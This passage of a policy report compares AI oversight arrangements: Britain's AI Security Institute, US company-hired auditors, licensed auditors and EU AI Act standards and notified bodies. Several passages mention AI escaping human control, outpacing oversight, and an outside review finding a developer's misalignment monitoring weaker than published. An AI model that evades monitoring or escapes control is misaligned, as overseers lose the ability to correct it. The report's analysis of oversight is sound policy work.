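The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a separate committee of MPs and peers, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain. That remit could include the housing software as well as frontier models.

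Giving AISI the powers would be cheaper than setting up a second public body. AISI already has the staff, tools and contacts, and a new body would compete with it for the same small group of experts.

Even so, there are good reasons to keep testing separate from regulation. Companies would tell AISI less if it could use what they said to punish them. A regulator also has to consider matters outside the expertise of AISI's scientists, such as whether a delay would be fair to a company or what the public would tolerate. And if AISI approved a model that later caused a disaster, it would have to investigate its own tests. After the Grenfell fire, the government gave a similar reason for refusing to let the construction regulator certify products.

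A small regulator could order tests and have AISI run them, much as the police send samples to a forensic laboratory. AISI would report what the model did, and the regulator would decide whether the company could legally release it. Companies would still be more guarded with AISI, because its results could count against them. That seems acceptable when the tests are for the most dangerous abilities, but I would keep AISI's informal research with companies separate from any test the regulator ordered.

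### The government's answer

Ministers have moved towards the critics' position but have not agreed to a regulator. In the October statement, Narayan wrote that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own products. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the minister promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister also told developers not to release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control, but no British law yet requires them to comply.

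The government's main legislation in this area is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is now in the House of Lords. It covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering how the regime could also deal with near misses and AI systems that escape human control.

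This would help a hospital prepare for an attack by an AI agent, but a duty on hospitals cannot replace a duty on developers. A hospital can report that something broke into its records, but the developer may be the only one who knows that the same model behaved strangely in a test three months earlier.

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, in unusually blunt terms for a public body (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the main passages. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than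 people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham replied in public the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which Burnham wants to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

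- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI and offered AISI's help to other countries. The recent budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI will get only part of it. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He announced no British bill to compel testing and no new regulator. Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, so a formal reply to the ten gaps should come in January 2027.

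The announcement does give AISI a new role. Until now AISI has mostly designed tests for its own use, but it is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Other countries could soon be negotiating over its drafts.

The directors' letter suggests what those drafts can sensibly contain. If nobody knows whether today's safety techniques will work on stronger models, a standard cannot guarantee that a model using them is under control. It can still require a developer to report incidents, record its tests and let outsiders repeat them. The United States and China would both have to agree to such a standard for it to cover most frontier developers, which is a good reason to keep it short.

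### American companies hire their own auditors

The United States has started with voluntary promises by AI companies. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. In early December, the government's AI task force published dates for these promises, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

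| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan for technical safety controls, with dates |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

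This approach is quick, and an auditor inside the company could see far more than AISI sees from outside. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they finish the standards that the auditors might check. Each company also writes its own internal standards. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

An auditor could use the extra month to improve the draft standards. It would then be judging its own advice, on top of the usual conflict of interest from being paid by the company it audits. Two companies could also pass their audits while meeting very different standards, and the public might not be able to tell.

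Other Americans want firmer oversight. One proposal is an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of its rules.

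An AI version of FINRA could pay better salaries than a ministry and change its technical rules faster than a legislature. But the law makes FINRA membership compulsory, and a public regulator can reject FINRA's rules. A copy could easily leave out these two features, and it would then be only a trade association that inspects its members. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, which makes it hard for a few of them to dominate it. If six AI companies funded a standards body, losing any one of them could leave it without enough money to operate.

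*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, would give the government much more of the work. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. They would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies and watch decisions as they happened, as federal examiners do at large banks.

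This plan would fill the first gap on the British committee's list, and resident examiners could check what a company does with a model before release. I doubt six months is long enough, because testers still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to cause harm, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh the radioactive material in a building. Examiners who spend years in one company may also adopt its views, so the government would need to move them between companies.

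### What an outside reviewer can settle

A hypothetical case shows what an outside reviewer with good access could contribute. Suppose a developer publishes a report concluding that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. It then lets the reviewer examine the evidence, including unpublished material.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it disagreed about why. It thought the main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

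A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would omit whether a model is safe because of good safeguards or because it is weak. The reason matters for later releases. A stronger model with the same safeguards may be safe too, but if the current model is safe because it is weak, the conclusion might not hold for the next release.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert could not have learned this from the published report.

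METR called the evidence about the models "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A government inspector would have had the same immature methods, so more independence would not have solved this problem. METR also had no power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring. Anthropic did let METR publish an unflattering review, which is encouraging, but a company that expected a worse one might never have invited METR.

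### State testers, paid auditors or licensed auditors

The table applies the report's five questions to these arrangements, which divide the work very differently. No full system of licensed auditors for frontier models exists yet, so the last column describes a hypothetical one in which the law requires audits.

| Question | AISI | Auditors under the White House pledge | Licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
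| Who writes the standard? | AISI designs its own tests | Each company | The state sets goals, and auditors develop methods |
| Who checks against it? | AISI | An auditor the company hires | A licensed auditor |
| Who checks the checkers? | Ministers and Parliament | Nobody in particular | The body that grants licences |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The company | The company |
| What happens to those who ignore it? | Nothing, legally | Nothing, legally | A penalty, or a ban on sales |

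State testers are the best choice where a test needs secret knowledge. To check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to know how such weapons are made, and few governments would want several private firms to hold that information. AISI also doesn't depend on fees from developers. But it sees mainly what developers choose to show it, and its 100 specialists are too few to work inside every company.

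Auditors chosen by the company can start work immediately, and companies may share more with them. But the small number of clients is a serious problem. If three audit firms split the six American companies equally, each would have two clients, and a firm that lost one after a harsh report would lose half its income from this work. Pollution auditors in Gujarat made up readings to please clients who mattered far less to them.

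Licensing would help only if the regulator inspected auditors' work and revoked licences. California's scheme for designated checkers is voluntary, so a developer there can do without one. In Britain, the regulator could assign auditors to developers and set the fee, as Gujarat did after its experiment, so that an auditor would have little to gain from a lenient report. The regulator could also ask AISI to repeat a sample of the tests.

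Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a first step towards this, in which AISI would help define what firms must be able to do before they test AI for critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met the requirements. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit. Their proposal would give UKAS something definite to assess, which DSIT's 2025 roadmap found lacking for most AI auditors. But AISI is short of time as well as people, and helping British companies win contracts could distract it from testing models.

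I would have state testers check for the most dangerous abilities and assigned auditors examine what happens inside the companies, with a regulator that can enforce access for both. The regulator could begin without a complete theory of AI safety. A first law could require developers that sell frontier models in Britain to give AISI access four weeks before release, report serious incidents and publish which version AISI had tested. If AISI had not finished after four weeks, the company could release the model unless the regulator found a specific danger and gave its reasons in writing. The deadline would stop slow testing from delaying a product indefinitely, and the access requirement would give an American company a clear answer the next time Washington asked it to keep a model from British testers.

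## The European Union: legal requirements with standards written by private bodies

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024. It is much broader than the law British ministers have repeatedly put off, which would cover a handful of frontier developers. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets separate rules for general-purpose models, and puts its most detailed duties on companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays. Private committees write most of the technical detail behind those duties, and the company often checks its own product.

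### From a law to a standard

Much European product law has worked this way since 1985. Lawmakers set "essential requirements" and private standards bodies work out how to meet them, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a February 2026 reply to a complaint about AI standards. For AI, the steps are:

1. The European Parliament and the member states' governments pass the requirements. Article 17 of the Act, for instance, lists what a company's quality management system must cover but gives little detail on how to run one.
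2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards. These are two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies.
3. Experts from the national bodies draft each standard in a committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend, explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote.
4. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the finished text against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

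Once that reference appears, authorities must presume that a company following the "harmonised standard" meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can ignore the standard, but must then persuade inspectors that its own method is good enough. Despite this presumption, officials can still act if software built to the standard harms people.

### A vendor that checks itself

Suppose the vendor in the housing example is British and sells its software to a council in Ireland after the high-risk duties begin. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including software that helps public authorities decide who gets essential services. The Act's preamble lists housing assistance as one of these services.

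The vendor must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs, measure accuracy and design the software so that a housing officer can overrule it. It records all this in a technical file and checks its work against the law. It then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the software complies, under the procedure in *Annex VI* (INNOQ's unofficial copy of the legal text). It adds a CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Before using the software, the Irish council must assess how it could affect people's rights.

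Even under Europe's strict law, nobody outside the company has to test the housing software before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that the same is true for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and education.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A company can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Where these do not exist, it normally needs a notified body, a private assessor that a member state has designated. Without standards, facial recognition therefore faces a stricter check, while the housing vendor still assesses its own software but has less guidance.

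Self-assessment under the Act is still stronger than a voluntary questionnaire. A national inspector can demand the technical file, and a company that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The vendor would also find it harder to claim quietly that the law does not cover its product, as New York employers can, because a company that thinks its listed system does too minor a task to be high-risk must document its reasons and register the system anyway.

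The Commission can also extend outside checks to the other seven areas without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. British policy on AI assurance has no comparable route from voluntary to compulsory checks.

### A product that needs an outside assessor

Because European medical device law already requires a notified body to assess software that looks for lung cancer on X-rays, the AI Act classes that software as high-risk. The medical assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the maker does not need a second one.

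Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and the technical file for the product. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the data used to train and test the software. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model.

These rights are probably the Act's biggest advantage over the British approach to outside audits. DSIT's 2025 roadmap offered auditors no such rights. A European maker that refuses to open its files cannot get the certificate it needs to sell the product.

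After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment, but improvements the maker described in the original file do not. The MHRA's sandbox led to a similar idea for British devices.

| Question | Housing software | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Lawmakers set requirements, and CEN and CENELEC add detail | The same, alongside medical device standards |
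| Who checks against it? | The vendor | The maker, then a notified body |
| Who checks the checkers? | Nobody routinely, though inspectors can examine the file | National authorities, which designate and monitor notified bodies |
| Who pays? | The vendor | The maker, including the notified body's fees |
| What happens to those who ignore it? | They must prove compliance another way, and face fines or a sales ban if they break the law | The same, but they also cannot sell without a certificate |

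### One finished standard

The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. By early December 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared to have legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that it took effect on 14 October. The housing vendor could follow this standard fully and still have no approved method for measuring bias.

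Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in preparation. The first number overstates progress, because the published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The table shows four standards that companies need for their legal duties. Its details come from Digital Policy Alert, the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

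| Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In force since October |
| Risk management | Draft sent to national bodies in May |
| Cyber security | Draft sent to national bodies in May, eight months late, with publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Logs | Draft sent to national bodies in May, fifteen months late, with publication forecast for May 2027 |

The European Standard on AI security that grew out of Britain's code partly overlaps with the unfinished cyber security standard, but following it has not so far given companies the legal presumption of conformity.

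### Why the standards are late

Committees of volunteers usually take years to agree on a technical text, and the committee writing the EU's AI standards also had to turn a new law on people's rights into tests. European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

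Adopting an existing international standard would have saved time, and ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management. The Commission rejected it because its concept of "risk" and its overall aim differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. The rejection was reasonable, but it meant the committee had to write a new standard.

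In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if national bodies had already approved the draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on an approved draft would wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. Companies get the standard sooner, but if a national body spots a mistake in a generally good draft, companies may use the standard for years before the mistake is corrected.

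### Moving the deadline

The duties for Annex III systems, such as the housing software, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those for products such as medical devices would have followed a year later. Neither companies nor national authorities were ready.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start of the duties depend on when standards were available. The law firm CMS explains that the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or twelve months after for products. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 and, for products, 2 August 2028. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and made these the fixed start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the change and gives the late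 standards and slow national preparations as reasons.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the new ones leave little room for further delay. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If the standard on logs appears on schedule at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to review this one, the housing vendor will have about three months to apply it before the duties begin.

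The delay also lasts longer for some products. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore gain by launching early and then avoiding major improvements. The Act as passed in 2024 gave existing systems for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

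Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and most of those requirements remain. The Omnibus does let small firms use a shorter form for their technical file and a simpler quality management system. This would help the three-person housing firm, because the extra 16 months postpone its costs but do not reduce them.

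The delay makes applicants for housing and jobs wait longer for legal protection. But starting on time without standards would have favoured large companies, which can afford lawyers to work out what a vague requirement means. Lawmakers deserve more criticism for choosing the original dates before anyone knew how long the standards would take than for the delay itself.

Notified bodies are a further bottleneck. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that authorities might not start designating assessors under the Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess all their clients' medical AI. The Omnibus lets many existing notified bodies assess AI products in the meantime, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation. The regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months. On that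 reading, it ends six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so slow designations could still leave manufacturers without an assessor.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Critics object that harmonised standards let private committees make choices that elected lawmakers should make. Defenders reply that lawmakers do make those choices and the committees only work out the technical details.

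The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards shows why the two are hard to separate. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. The Act requires the housing vendor to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, but it sets no limit on the gap between ethnic groups. A standard that set a limit would be interpreting the law, but without one the vendor would have to choose.

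The system has some safeguards. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that officials read the standards critically. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the private standards fail. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so. That is understandable, because it would have to settle the disputes that have slowed JTC 21.

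### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that big technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see the committee's minutes or find out whom its members work for.

The Commission answered that a 2025 survey of the committee found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients and does not have to disclose them. A headcount also does not show who has the time to write the drafts. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, but few charities can.

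The Commission also noted that companies will have to use the standards and have knowledge that nobody else has. The EU funds other groups to provide some balance. Its grants for all standards work average about €1.37 million a year for a consumer body and €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

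The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or employer, and the Commission said it did not have the members' affiliations. If officials do not know who employs the experts, they cannot easily judge whether industry dominates.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and concluding that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to push standards bodies to be more open. The committee could publish its members' employers and clients with almost no effort, which would let outsiders check the Commission's claim about balance.

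### Laws that people have to buy

National standards bodies sell most European Standards, so a small company may have to pay to read the standard that offers the easiest way to comply with the law. A rejected housing applicant may have to buy the same standard to find out what the vendor should have tested.

European judges have become uneasy about this arrangement. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott*, a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profit groups then asked the Commission for free copies of four standards. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts how the Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024. The Court found that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the commercial interests of the standards bodies.

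The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once its reference is in the Official Journal. On that reasoning, anyone should now be able to ask for EN 18286. The Commission does not accept the same duty for drafts and minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court has not decided whether the duty covers them.

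Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work. If they had to give away every text with legal effect, taxpayers or member companies would need to replace the lost income. ETSI publishes its standards for free, but it relies heavily on fees from members, many of which are large companies. Public funding would be fairer for standards that help people comply with a law, and would make the committee less dependent on industry.

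### How an approved product deceived its assessor

Notified bodies can fail even when the standards are clear. Hundreds of thousands of women, about 47,000 of them in Britain, received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and the implants' design. The design specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

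TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial gel and the paperwork for it. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

Women who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. The body had to act only if it had evidence that something might be wrong. Yet PIP's invoices could have shown that it was buying too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold.

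The EU had begun to change the rules by then. From 2013, national authorities and Commission experts jointly inspected notified bodies for medical devices, and the Commission recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. A 2017 regulation requires these visits at least once every five years and requires auditors to test samples of the product.

The PIP case needs a different remedy from the Gujarat case, where the auditors themselves were dishonest. PIP deceived its auditors, so a better-paid or randomly assigned auditor following the same rules might also have missed the fraud.

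A software company could try a similar trick by submitting one version for approval and selling another. This is easier to detect than the wrong silicone. The notified body could obtain a copy from a hospital and compare its digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) with the approved version's. Software that runs on the maker's own computers is harder to check, because the hospital never holds a copy. An assessor could send test X-rays through the hospital's account and compare the answers with those recorded in the approved file.

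The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not specifically require surprise ones. Medical device law will still subject the maker of the X-ray software to surprise audits, but a facial recognition company may not face any, even though its product could lead the police to identify the wrong person.

### Britain's voice in European standards

BSI kept its membership of CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU, so British experts can help draft their AI standards and BSI can comment on them. Membership also requires BSI to publish European Standards as British ones, so EN 18286 becomes a British Standard even though the law it supports does not apply in Great Britain.

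BSI has less influence over the final decision. Under a 2022 change to EU law, only national standards bodies from inside the European system may decide whether to adopt standards that the Commission has requested. British experts can still influence the drafting, which often matters more because most of a standard's content is fixed before the vote. But they have little leverage if they fail to persuade the other countries.

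### Whose certificate counts?

The AI Act applies to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever the company is based. The British housing vendor would also need a representative in the EU to keep its documents available for inspectors.

Since the vendor assesses its own software, it could hire a British auditor to help. No EU authority would need to recognise that auditor. The audit would count as evidence in the vendor's file, and its value would depend on how well the auditor did the work. British assurance firms could find many customers this way, because most uses in Annex III need no notified body.

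The X-ray company could not use a British certificate. British assessors lost their status as EU notified bodies when the Brexit transition ended, and neither the trade agreement between Britain and the EU nor UKAS accreditation restores it. BSI avoids the problem through a Dutch subsidiary that is a notified body for medical devices, but a small British assessor may not be able to afford a second office and a second designation.

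Recognition also works mostly in one direction. Britain accepts the CE mark on medical devices, while the EU does not accept British approvals. A company that wants to sell in both markets therefore has good reason to go to a European notified body first and may never need a British one. Accepting the CE mark keeps products available to British patients, but it moves skilled assessment work and some safety decisions out of the country.

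### The cost of two sets of tests

British companies already have to duplicate some work, because a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not give its holder the legal presumption under Article 17. The housing vendor could reuse many of its policies and records for EN 18286, but would have to rework its risk assessment around harm to applicants.

The duplication would be much worse if Britain wrote its own compulsory test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a separate British test cost £50,000 and an Irish vendor expected to make £40,000 a year from British councils. The vendor would lose money in the first year, and again whenever a major update required a new test. It might therefore stay out of the British market, which would leave councils with fewer products to choose from.

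Britain could reduce this risk by accepting evidence prepared for the EU and asking only for what is missing. For example, a council could accept a vendor's European technical file but require someone independent to repeat the bias test, which the Act does not demand for housing software. The vendor would then pay for one extra test instead of a second full assessment.
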